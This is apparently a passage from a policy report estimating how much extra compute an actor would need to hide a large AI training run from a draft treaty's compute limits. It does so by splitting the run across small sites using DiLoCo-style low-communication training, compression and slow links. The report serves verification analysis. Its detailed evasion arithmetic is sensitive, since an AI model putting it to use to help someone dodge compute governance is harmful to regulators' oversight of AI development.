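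The last column follows from the minimum number of serial steps, S_min. Each update starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so the steps have to happen one after another however many chips the evader owns. In this example, S_min is about 47,000, and a run at the critical batch size takes 95,000 steps. Training on ten times the data multiplies S_min by about 3.5, based on the exponent from Bergsma and colleagues.

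Epoch AI applies the same reasoning to data centres, where chips that share a layer must also exchange results several times within each step. Assuming 120 layers, a delay of 9 microseconds per exchange, a 4-million-token batch and three months of training, it calculates that no run could exceed about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, which is far above any proposed threshold. An evader who keeps each full copy of the model inside one site avoids most of these delays. Even with a delay of 100 milliseconds per update, the 47,000 steps in the example would lose only about 80 minutes. The main slowdown is the time needed to send the gradient between sites.

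Making the permitted sites smaller does not tighten this limit. A site with half the chips needs half as many tokens to stay busy during an exchange of the same length, so the evader can split the same batch across twice as many sites. At 25 gigabits per second, the limit is about 1,200 H100s in total, however the evader groups them, until the sites become too small to hold the model. Smaller sites do force the evader to rent more buildings and risk more inspections, but a verifier who wants the batch size to limit the run has to restrict the links between sites.

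### What the choice of optimizer changes

Most of these measurements used Adam or AdamW. Muon, another optimizer, seems to hold up better at large batches. Essential AI compared Muon with AdamW on models of up to 4 billion parameters, with batches of up to 16 million tokens. AdamW needed more tokens to reach the same loss, and the ratio of its token count to Muon's did not shrink as batches grew. *Muon* (2025) reports that Muon's advantage grows with batch size and that Muon needs about half of AdamW's compute overall.

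*Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) found, by contrast, that Muon's advantage with a 320-million-parameter model was clearest at small and moderate batches and narrowed at the largest ones. It also found that Muon's critical batch size rises when the developer lowers momentum, the setting that controls how much of the earlier gradients each update retains.

Muon helps an evader relative to an open developer only if its advantage grows with batch size. If Muon needed half as many tokens at every batch size, the critical batch size would stay the same. The run would need fewer steps, but an open developer using Muon would save just as much compute, so the penalty multiplier would not change. The evidence is divided on whether the advantage grows with batch size.

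### How firmly the limit binds an evader

Diminishing returns from larger batches are well established, but for runs of more than a trillion tokens, the batch size at which they begin is uncertain by a factor of several. Forecasts that depend on it can change greatly. Epoch AI originally assumed that batch size could grow with the cube root of model size, and estimated that large clusters would begin to lose efficiency at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Using the law from Zhang and colleagues instead raised the estimate to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

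An evader can also loosen the limit within ordinary training by starting with a few sites and adding more as the critical batch size grows. Merrill and colleagues tested a growing batch on a 1-billion-parameter model and 608 billion tokens, followed by a shorter final stage. Doubling the batch twice saved 43% of the steps and gave a loss of 2.543, compared with 2.549 for a constant small batch, though the small-batch model did slightly better on question-answering tasks. A third run used the largest batch, 16.8 million tokens, from the beginning. This allowed four times the parallelism of the small batch and saved 75% of the steps, with a loss of 2.551, only 0.002 higher than the small-batch run.

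Memory limits loosen the limit on batch size because they push the evader towards a small model trained on extra text, and the critical batch size grows with the amount of text. In Rahman's 34-site example, the extra text raises the critical batch size about 2.5-fold, based on the exponent from Bergsma and colleagues. The evader can then spread the work over more sites, but still needs extra compute because the model size is a poor choice.

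The limit's largest gap is that it leaves out low-communication training, in which clusters don't exchange updates at every step. With an exchange every 19 steps, as in Rahman's example, a run of 95,000 steps needs only 5,000 exchanges. Charles and colleagues also found that DiLoCo worked best with larger batches than ordinary training did, at every number of replicas they tried. But replicas that start from the same weights learn many of the same things, so averaging more of them still brings diminishing returns. Rahman counts this as a separate loss, usually the largest part of his efficiency factor, η. In his design with 625 sites, η falls to 0.15.

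## Efficiency loss of low-communication training

Most current low-communication training methods descend from DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which a Google DeepMind team published in 2023. DiLoCo loses almost no model quality with two replicas. With eight, it needed 25 to 35% more compute in the largest carefully tuned comparison. The published figures for hundreds or thousands of replicas are extrapolations.

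### How DiLoCo works

All M replicas start a round with the same weights, θ. Each one trains on its own share of the text for H steps, using an ordinary "inner" optimizer such as AdamW, without contacting the others. By then the copies have drifted apart. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with:

Δₘ = θ − θₘ

The result is called a pseudo-gradient, because it records how far the replica moved over H steps and not the slope at a single point. The replicas then average their pseudo-gradients:

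Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M

Finally, an "outer" optimizer uses Δ to update the shared weights, and every replica copies the result and begins the next round. If the outer optimizer simply subtracted Δ from θ, the new weights would be the plain average of the replicas' weights. DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum instead, which adds part of the movement from earlier rounds:

v ← 0.9v + Δ

θ ← θ − r × (Δ + 0.9v)

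Here v is a running total of past movement, and r is the outer learning rate, which sets the step size. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that the original team got much better models with momentum than with plain averaging.

A pseudo-gradient is as large as an ordinary gradient, but each replica sends one only every H steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. Between sends, however, each replica follows gradients from only a fraction of the batch. Decoupled DiLoCo found that the pseudo-gradients of different replicas were almost at right angles. The average of eight such vectors is only about 35% as long as each of them (1/√8), so much of what each replica did cancels out. Some of what cancels is noise that ordinary training would also average away, so the shrinkage alone does not measure the efficiency loss.

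### What later versions changed

The original DiLoCo sends the whole pseudo-gradient in one burst while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev et al., 2025) instead splits the model into fragments of three layers and exchanges them at different times, which lowers peak traffic. The replicas keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge it when it arrives. They also send each number in 4 bits instead of 32.

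Douillard and colleagues tested the full method on a 1-billion-parameter model with two replicas and an exchange every 100 steps. After 250 billion tokens, the loss was 2.45, the same as in ordinary training, and the replicas had exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. DiLoCo needs about two-thirds more memory than ordinary training if everything stays on the chips, because it has to store the old shared weights and the momentum. But they calculate that a 100-billion-parameter model would need only 2% more chip memory if the host computers stored most of this data and loaded one fragment at a time. A limit on chip memory would therefore do little extra to stop DiLoCo.

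*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested the overlap alone, deliberately leaving out fragments, on 1.5-billion-parameter models. With an overlap of five steps, training broke down after about 900 steps under one group of settings and after about 500 under the settings from the Streaming DiLoCo paper. This suggests that fragments keep training stable when updates arrive late, and that a developer who picks parts from several methods risks losing the run. It is not a failed replication of the full method, which includes fragments.

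A third version, SparseLoCo, compresses the updates much further. Volunteers used it to train Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, over the internet. Each replica divides its pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so the replica sends 64 × 14 / 4,096, or about 0.22 bits per parameter. That is 146 times less than 32 bits, but only 73 times less than the 16 bits that many ordinary runs use. The replica stores whatever it did not send and adds 95% of it to the next pseudo-gradient, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent. Douillard and colleagues had found that dropping numbers harmed the model much more than rounding them, but the methods they describe do not carry dropped numbers forward in this way.

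Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) lets replicas train without waiting for each other. Each replica sends fragments of its model to a central synchronizer, which can update a fragment as soon as one replica has reported, usually after a short grace period for the rest. Google's team tested this with eight replicas on two generations of chips. The slowest replica ran 18% behind the fastest before the team added further variation. When the synchronizer waited for all eight, the system did useful work 84% of the time. Updating after the first replica reported raised that to 100%, but the model's average score on vision tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace period kept useful work at 100% and restored the score to 37.0. Without the grace period, an evader with a mix of chips would have to choose between idle time and a worse model.

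### What the scaling study found

The most thorough measurements come from Charles and colleagues, who trained models of seven sizes from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight replicas. They used about 20 tokens per parameter and an exchange every 30 steps. For each combination they kept the best result from a search over the batch size and both learning rates, and they tuned the ordinary runs the same way. They then trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters with settings predicted from the smaller ones, but not with eight replicas.

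| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |

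The table gives the difference in final loss from ordinary training, so a positive number means a worse model. Using more replicas increases the loss at almost every model size, and up to 2.4 billion parameters, the increase is smaller for larger models. For four replicas at 4 billion parameters, the paper reports a difference of +0.18%, but the losses it lists, 2.230 and 2.224, give +0.27%.

To describe these results, Charles and colleagues fitted a curve for each number of replicas, in which N is the number of parameters:

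L = A × N^(−a)

| Method | A | a |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 18.129 | 0.0953 |
| DiLoCo, 1 replica | 18.363 | 0.0961 |
| DiLoCo, 2 replicas | 18.768 | 0.0969 |
| DiLoCo, 4 replicas | 19.762 | 0.0992 |
| DiLoCo, 8 replicas | 21.051 | 0.1018 |

Runs with more replicas start out worse (a higher A) but improve faster with model size (a higher a), so each DiLoCo curve eventually crosses the curve for ordinary training. The curve for two replicas crosses at about 2.5 billion parameters, which matches the results. The curves for four and eight replicas cross at roughly 4 billion and 10 billion. If that held, an evader with eight sites would lose no model quality on any large model.

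The larger runs give some reason to doubt that the efficiency loss disappears with scale. The fitted curves predicted that training with four replicas would beat ordinary training by about 0.35% at 10 billion parameters, but it did 0.29% worse. The gap was 0.26% at 2.4 billion parameters, so it had stopped shrinking. The settings for the two largest sizes were predictions, and better tuning might have helped the four-replica runs, but it might have helped the ordinary runs as well.

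Charles and colleagues tried synchronization intervals from 1 to 300 steps and found that the interval mattered less than the number of replicas. Synchronizing at every step gave the worst models. At longer intervals, the loss rose slowly as the interval grew, and more slowly for larger models. Training on 4 or 16 times the usual amount of text did not change this pattern, although they tested this with no more than four replicas. This helps an evader whose sites can hold only a small model and who has to train it on extra text.

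### Why the same tables support two readings

Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo can outperform ordinary training. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), however, Epoch AI cites the same study as showing that going from 1 to 8 nodes is equivalent to cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI naively extends this loss to 10,000 nodes and estimates that the run would need about six times the compute of centralized training.

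Both statements match the data, but they refer to different columns. DiLoCo with one replica beats ordinary training at every model size. DiLoCo with two replicas does so from 2.4 billion parameters upwards, and with four or eight it never does. An open developer could also use the outer optimizer, so one-replica DiLoCo is the fairer baseline for measuring an evader's penalty. At 2.4 billion parameters, eight replicas have a compute multiplier of about 1.35 against that baseline and 1.25 against ordinary training.

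The 1.5 is close to what we get from a single formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their DiLoCo runs:

L = 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

Compute grows with the square of N in these runs, so making up for the use of M replicas takes M^(2 × 0.0116/0.0985), or M^0.236, times the compute. This is 1.6 times the compute for eight replicas and 8.8 times for 10,000. Epoch AI does not show how it calculated its figures of 1.5 for eight replicas and 6 for 10,000, but both fit a power law with a slightly lower exponent, 0.195.

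One weakness of such a rule is that it gives the same penalty for every model size, although the penalty depended heavily on size. If we apply Epoch AI's method to the 35-million-parameter models alone, the multiplier is 2.3 for eight replicas and 37 for 10,000. For the 2.4-billion-parameter models, it is 1.35 for eight replicas and 3.8 for 10,000.

The rule also assumes that each doubling of the number of replicas raises the compute needed by the same percentage. At 2.4 billion parameters, the increase was 5.5% from one replica to two, 8% from two to four, and 18% from four to eight. If the increase kept growing with each doubling, 10,000 replicas would need far more than six times the compute. Charles and colleagues tried four formulas for the combined effect of model size and number of replicas, and this one was the worst at predicting held-out losses. The best one changes the exponent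 on model size by a fixed amount for each added replica, so with 10,000 replicas it would wrongly predict that larger models do worse than smaller ones.

The 96-replica run by Belilovsky and colleagues provides a check on Epoch AI's rule, which gives a multiplier of 2.4 for that many replicas. On the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, the run's loss corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.5 against an ordinary run with the same optimizer and 2.2 against the best ordinary run, though the conversion is rough because the two teams used different data. The rule therefore holds reasonably well up to about a hundred replicas, and the penalty added by each doubling does not seem to keep rising, at least with newer optimizers. The sixfold penalty at 10,000 replicas is still a guess, because it assumes the rule holds for about a hundred times as many replicas as this run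 used.

### Covenant-72B and centralized models

Covenant-72B is much larger than any of these experiments. Its developers trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND formula. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, with an average of 16.9, and at least 70 took part at some point. Each participant needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips, which together equal about 18 H100s, so every participant would have been slightly over the draft treaty's limit for unregistered clusters.

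Participants trained for 20 minutes (30 steps), then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The figure had been 82.1% for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024.

However, the 94.5% figure is hard to reconcile with the stated link speeds. At 0.22 bits per parameter, each update is about 2 gigabytes. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At those speeds, sending one update would take more than two minutes, and fetching the other 19 would take about ten minutes. The 70 seconds would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes per second, eight times faster. An analyst should not assume that a site with a 100-megabit line could keep its chips this busy.

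To judge the quality of the model, Lidin and colleagues compared it with two centralized models of similar size:

| Benchmark | Covenant-72B | K2 (65 billion parameters) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
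| WinoGrande (pronoun resolution) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| Average of all seven benchmarks | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B used 13% less compute than K2 and has almost the same average score. After further training as chatbots, K2 did much better on school mathematics problems (79.0 against 63.9), but Covenant-72B did better on a harder set (26.3 against 19.1).

This comparison shows that widely separated sites can produce a competent large model, but it does not measure the penalty. LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, and Covenant-72B had newer and probably better training text, including some instruction data near the end of training. A centralized run on the same text might have done clearly better. Lidin and colleagues say that the comparisons are not fully controlled, and they attribute their model's weaker results on some benchmarks to the data. Better data could equally be hiding a loss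 from splitting the run. They say that small-scale experiments also showed gains over ordinary AdamW training on the same data, but there was no ordinary run at 72 billion parameters.

### The gap between the tests and the frontier

The largest runs have the weakest baselines:

| Run | Parameters | Replicas | Compute (FLOP) | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | 2.4 billion | 8 | 7 × 10²⁰ | Ordinary run, by loss |
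| Douillard and colleagues | 1 billion | 2 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | Ordinary run, by loss |
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | Ordinary run, by loss |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 5 billion | 8 | 3 × 10²² | Ordinary run, by benchmarks |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | up to 20 | 4.8 × 10²³ | Other developers' models |

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the biggest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. But the draft treaty's ban begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, and volunteers have already used almost half that much to train Covenant-72B. The best-controlled test with eight replicas, however, used less than a thousandth of the threshold.

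The efficiency loss could be larger at that scale because a bigger hidden run would probably need more sites, and the number of replicas has the strongest effect on the loss. The replicas also have to share the text processed in each step. In Charles and colleagues' fit, the best total batch size grows only as the number of replicas to the power 0.34, so each of 64 replicas would get about a quarter as much text per step as each of eight. With enough replicas, each site would have too little work per step to keep its chips busy.

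Tuning is another problem, because developers can't search over settings in a frontier run as Charles and colleagues did with their small models. The Covenant-72B developers had to adjust their settings during the run. They held the learning rate flat for 13,500 steps when too few participants turned up, and later cut the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 when the loss stopped improving. Epoch AI also points out that developers have yet to test many of these techniques at scale or in combination.

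Other factors would make the loss smaller. Larger models tolerate both more replicas and less frequent exchanges, at least over the range that Charles and colleagues tuned. Improvements to the outer update could also help. Decoupled DiLoCo averages the lengths and directions of the pseudo-gradients separately, which stops the update from shrinking as replicas are added, and reports that this helps with larger numbers of replicas.

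Epoch AI expects the supply of chips, rather than network links, to limit the size of decentralized runs in the near term. The largest volunteer project it cites as a precedent, the protein-simulation project Folding@home, peaked at a speed that would produce about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. But a state or large company that already owns enough chips would not face this limit, and the efficiency loss from splitting the run would matter more to it.

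### How fast the loss has shrunk

Progress is easiest to measure in traffic. INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates every 100 steps in 8 bits per number, which is 400 times less traffic than sending 32-bit gradients at every step. Covenant-72B exchanged updates every 30 steps but compressed them 146-fold, which cut traffic about 4,400-fold. Traffic per parameter therefore fell by another factor of 11 in little more than a year, while the largest decentralized run grew about eightfold. Epoch AI estimates that decentralized runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold a year for frontier runs.

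How the compute penalty has changed is less clear, because no study has run the same test on methods from different years. In 2025, Charles and colleagues found that using eight replicas raised loss by 1.1% at 2.4 billion parameters. In 2026, the Decoupled DiLoCo team found no clear difference between eight replicas and ordinary training at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. After 1 trillion tokens, the team's 5-billion-parameter models averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks with eight replicas and 70.1 with ordinary training.

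These benchmarks are too coarse to rule out a moderate penalty. When Douillard and colleagues gave an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model 2.5 times as much training, its average score on three similar benchmarks rose by only 1.9 points. At that rate, wasting a sixth of the compute (a multiplier of 1.2) would lower the average by about 0.4 points, which is as much as the Google team's ordinary runs differed from each other. The penalty for eight replicas may have fallen from 1.25 to nearly 1 in a year, or it may hardly have changed.

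Results also depend on who runs the method. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper cites a 2025 study by Acker and colleagues in which a version of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training, and later fine-tuning did not close the gap. An evader without Google's experience might do no better than Acker's group did.

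## Throughput loss over slow links between sites

With low-communication training, sites exchange updates less often, but each exchange can still take hours over an ordinary internet line. On dedicated fibre, the chips lose only a few percent of their time. On a 100-megabit line, ordinary training would leave them idle more than 99% of the time, and an evader needs to both exchange updates rarely and compress them heavily to recover most of that time.

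### Calculating the wait

Let t_step be the time a site needs for one training step, H the number of steps between two exchanges, and t_comm the time one exchange takes. If the chips stop during the exchange, a full cycle lasts H × t_step + t_comm. The share of time they spend computing, their utilization, is then

U = H × t_step / (H × t_step + t_comm)

If the chips can keep training throughout the exchange, utilization stays at 1 until t_comm exceeds H × t_step. Beyond that point it is

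U = H × t_step / t_comm

Overlapping the exchange with the computing helps most when both take the same time, because utilization then doubles from 50% to 100%. It barely helps when the exchange takes many times longer than the computing.

At 16 bits per entry, the gradient of a model with 100 billion parameters fills 200 gigabytes, or 1.6 trillion bits. Sending it once takes 4 seconds at 400 gigabits per second, 27 minutes at 1 gigabit and 4.4 hours at 100 megabits. Suppose each site has 24 H100s, because 16 don't have enough memory for this model, and processes about 950,000 tokens per step. At 40% of the chips' rated speed, a step takes 60 seconds.

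| Link and method | Time for one transfer | Computing between exchanges | Utilization without overlap | Utilization with full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second | 4 seconds | 1 minute | 94% | 100% |
| 1 gigabit per second | 27 minutes | 1 minute | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| 100 megabits per second | 4.4 hours | 1 minute | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 100 megabits, 20 local steps | 4.4 hours | 20 minutes | 7% | 7.5% |
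| 100 megabits, 150-fold compression | 107 seconds | 1 minute | 36% | 56% |
| 100 megabits, both | 107 seconds | 20 minutes | 92% | 100% |

With both methods, the exchange adds about 5 seconds per step, only slightly more than an uncompressed exchange at 400 gigabits per second. Infrequent exchanges alone would not be enough. Without compression or overlap, the evader would have to train for 2,400 steps between exchanges to keep the chips busy 90% of the time, but the longest interval Charles and colleagues tested was 300 steps.

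The 92% is optimistic, however. Covenant-72B's compression was only 73-fold relative to 16-bit numbers, and at that ratio one transfer takes 3.6 minutes. A site also has to receive updates. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that when many machines average a list of numbers, each machine must receive about two numbers for every entry in the list, so even the uncompressed transfers in the table take about twice as long with many sites. If each of 20 sites on 100-megabit lines fetches the other 19 compressed updates separately, the transfers take 69 minutes and utilization without overlap falls to 22%. The evader would then need about 4.5 times the chip-hours of a run whose chips never wait, on top of any loss in learning. It could reduce the wait by exchanging updates less often, but the replicas would drift further apart.

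### When latency matters

Bandwidth is the number of bits a link carries per second. Latency is the delay before the first bit arrives, which over long distances depends mostly on the length of the cable. A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so it crosses 5,000 kilometres in about 25 milliseconds. Even if routing equipment raises the delay to 100 milliseconds, the delay is about a thousandth of the 107-second transfer in the example.

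The type of parallelism determines how often the chips incur this delay. In data parallelism, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, they incur it only twice per batch, once to combine the gradients and once to distribute the result. Tensor parallelism incurs it far more often. A model with 120 layers and four exchanges per layer needs 480 exchanges, one after another, in every step. If the chips that share a layer were 5,000 kilometres apart, latency would add 12 seconds to each step, on top of the time needed to send the data.

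Latency therefore becomes a serious problem for an evader whose sites are too small to hold a full copy of the model. It also matters more when training steps are very short, as they are on huge clusters. A developer can usually buy more bandwidth, but cannot reduce the delay below the time a signal takes to travel between sites.

### Large sites joined by fibre

Some large developers have good reasons to spread training across sites openly. The main one is that few places can supply several gigawatts of power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives a detailed plan for a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run in the eastern United States. The plan places data centres beside 23 gas power plants, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connects them with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Together the sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs, enough for a run of 5 × 10²⁸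 FLOP in 100 days.

Epoch AI considers a model with 72 trillion parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. Using a scaling law from Bergsma and colleagues, it sets the batch size at 1.1 billion tokens, which gives 1.8 million updates of about 4.8 seconds each. The links between sites carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. At that speed, sending the gradient takes about 190 milliseconds, and signal delay adds another 24. This lengthens the run by at most 5 days if the chips stop for every exchange, and by less if they keep computing during it. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for building the data centres.

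The batch size is the weakest part of this calculation. Epoch AI applies the law to 3,600 times more tokens than Bergsma and colleagues used in their longest run. A run at the critical batch size also needs twice the minimum amount of data, so a developer might prefer smaller batches. With a batch a fifth as large, each step would take about one second, and the same exchange would lengthen it by 22% if it did not overlap with computation. Faster links could shorten the exchange, but not below the 24-millisecond signal delay.

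NVIDIA measured the throughput loss in real training runs of Nemotron-4 340B, its 340-billion-parameter language model. It trained the model on 3,072 GPUs in a Chicago data centre, then on the same number split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away. A signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip. The GPUs ran at 51% of their rated speed in the single data centre and 49% across the two, so the split run kept over 96% of the throughput.

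The GPUs at each site first combined their gradients locally, so each long-distance exchange carried one combined gradient instead of thousands of separate ones. NVIDIA's software also split the exchange into chunks and sent them while the GPUs were computing. The sites synchronized as in ordinary training, so the method itself should not have slowed learning. The split therefore added about 4% to the chip-hours needed.

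NVIDIA, which sells the hardware and software for this kind of training, does not state the speed of the link or the length of the run, but the link must have been fast. If the GPUs were H100s and each step used 4 million tokens, a step took about 5.5 seconds, and sending a 680-gigabyte gradient without delaying the computation required nearly 1 terabit per second. On a 1-gigabit line, the same transfer would take 90 minutes. NVIDIA has also proposed building support for several data centres into its standard communication library, so that developers hardly have to change their training code.

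Public accounts of multi-site runs at frontier developers contain much less detail, and none of those described here gives a throughput. According to Epoch AI, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5, a 2025 model, across several data centre buildings, which Epoch AI guesses were close together. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, says that Google also trained its first Gemini model across several data centres. It quotes the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel, who said that Microsoft had signed contracts worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. Microsoft says it wants to train across distant regions, including at its Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Covenant-72B has much better public records but used far less compute than a frontier run.

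Transformer infers from the companies' preference for giant data centres that splitting a run must reduce efficiency substantially. Epoch AI instead attributes the preference to the added points of failure on long links, the harder engineering, the separate permits each site needs, and a single campus's ability to also run future methods that need more communication. NVIDIA's result favours Epoch AI's explanation, since companies would be unlikely to build gigawatt campuses just to avoid a 4% loss.

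The same article argues that hidden sites would need so much new fibre that the construction would reveal them, which is plausible for a frontier run. Epoch AI's design needs about 120 pairs of fibres on every stretch, with each pair carrying 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second. But just one of these channels could send the 200-gigabyte gradient of a 100-billion-parameter model in 2 seconds. A state may already own enough spare fibre for runs near the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a verifier cannot count on seeing new construction.

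### Limits inside a single site

An open cluster also loses throughput to data movement once it is large enough. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ multiply-and-add operations per second at 8-bit precision but can read only 3.35 terabytes per second from its main memory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that it needs to multiply matrices about 900 numbers wide and tall to run at full speed. Adding chips to a run of fixed size gives each chip smaller matrices to multiply and more data to exchange with the others.

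Epoch AI originally estimated that large clusters begin to lose efficiency at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, using its simulator, which searches for the fastest way to divide a given run among GPUs. At that size, a three-month run of an ordinary dense model on H100s falls below 80% of the utilization that a single GPU can sustain. That run size is 200 times the threshold in California's law, so an analyst estimating the penalty for a run of 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP can assume that the open cluster loses little efficiency this way. The simulator leaves out hardware failures, which slow real clusters well before that point.

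Beyond the limit, adding chips can still speed up training, but with diminishing returns. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilization is then inversely proportional to roughly the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips do only 4.6 to 5.6 times as much work. When latency is the constraint, adding chips doesn't speed up training.

In a simplified version of the model, the largest efficient run grows with the fourth power of the speed of the links between servers, so halving that speed would lower the limit 16-fold, to about 10²⁷ FLOP. The H100 has a slightly lower limit than the older A100 because NVIDIA increased its computing speed by more than its link speed.

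### DeepSeek-V3 and the H800

US export rules created something close to an experiment on link speed, because NVIDIA complied by selling Chinese customers the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model on 2,048 H800s. The links between chips in the same server ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of the H100's 900. To compensate, DeepSeek gave each server eight network cards of 400 gigabits per second, one for each chip.

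DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The experts sit on different chips, so the chips must send tokens back and forth at almost every layer. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a ratio of computing time to communication time of about 1 to 1. By the formulas above, the chips would have computed only about half the time if the two did not overlap. DeepSeek wrote a training schedule called DualPipe that ran nearly all of the communication at the same time as computing.

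The company made other changes to suit the hardware. It avoided tensor parallelism during training because that method depends on the links the export rules had slowed. It allowed each token to use experts on at most four servers, which reduced traffic between servers. It also reserved up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, or about 15%, for moving data, which left fewer for training. An H100 cluster would also have needed some units for traffic between servers.

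The chips processed 273 billion tokens a day, so the full 14.8 trillion would take 54 days. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) gives the total as 2.788 million chip-hours, or 57 days on 2,048 chips, so DeepSeek lost very little time to interruptions. Zhao and colleagues report that the chips delivered 39 to 44% of their rated 16-bit speed, depending on how one counts the arithmetic, which looks normal for a large run. But DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, for which the rated speed is twice as high, so the chips delivered only about half that percentage of their 8-bit rating.

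A better comparison would be the same model on chips with full-speed links. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 H100s at 368 trillion operations per second per chip. DeepSeek had reached 385 to 432 trillion on the H800, which has slower links. The two teams also used different software, batch sizes and numbers of chips, and may have counted operations differently, so the comparison suggests only that good engineering can make up for a difference of this size in link speed.

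DeepSeek did not train the model on H100s, so nobody knows exactly how much the slower links reduced its throughput. The throughput figures also leave out the engineers' time and any harm to the model from restricting which experts each token could use. DeepSeek is also a success story, and less skilled developers who lost more throughput on the same chips had little reason to publish their results.

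The supply of chips may have constrained DeepSeek more than the slower links did. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek's network design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited the cluster to just over 2,000.

The H800 case is only weak evidence that an evader could train efficiently across scattered sites. The export rules cut the bandwidth of one type of link by a little more than half, and DeepSeek still had a 400-gigabit network card for every chip. A 100-megabit line is 4,000 times slower than one of those cards, and a whole site would have to share it. Overlapping communication with computation can at most double utilization, so a schedule like DualPipe could not make up for the slower line. An evader would still need to compress the data and exchange it rarely.

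Slow links also make mixture-of-experts models harder to train. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The sites must exchange gradients for all of the parameters, so an exchange takes 18 times as long, relative to computing time, as it would for a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Sending the full 16-bit gradient once over a 100-megabit line would take 30 hours. At 16 bytes per parameter, training the model would also need about eight times the memory that the draft treaty allows at an unregistered site.

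An evader might have to train a dense model instead, which could take much more compute. Zhao and colleagues put training at 250 billion operations per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 2,448 billion for the dense Llama 3.1-405B, and claim that mixture-of-experts models perform at least as well as dense ones for about a tenth of the compute. DeepSeek is comparing its own model with another company's older one, trained on different data, so the real advantage is probably smaller. But if mixture-of-experts training saves even half the compute, an evader limited to dense models would need twice as much, not counting any time its chips spent waiting for data.

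## How the penalty differs for reinforcement learning

The losses described so far come from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that score well. Much of this work is inference, which an evader can spread over many sites with little penalty. If splitting a pretraining run triples the compute it needs, splitting a reinforcement-learning run might multiply its compute by only 1.4. That figure depends on several assumptions, some of them weak.

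### Generating, scoring and updating

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way over the internet. In the generation stage of each round, chips ran the current model on 256 problems and recorded 16 attempts at each.

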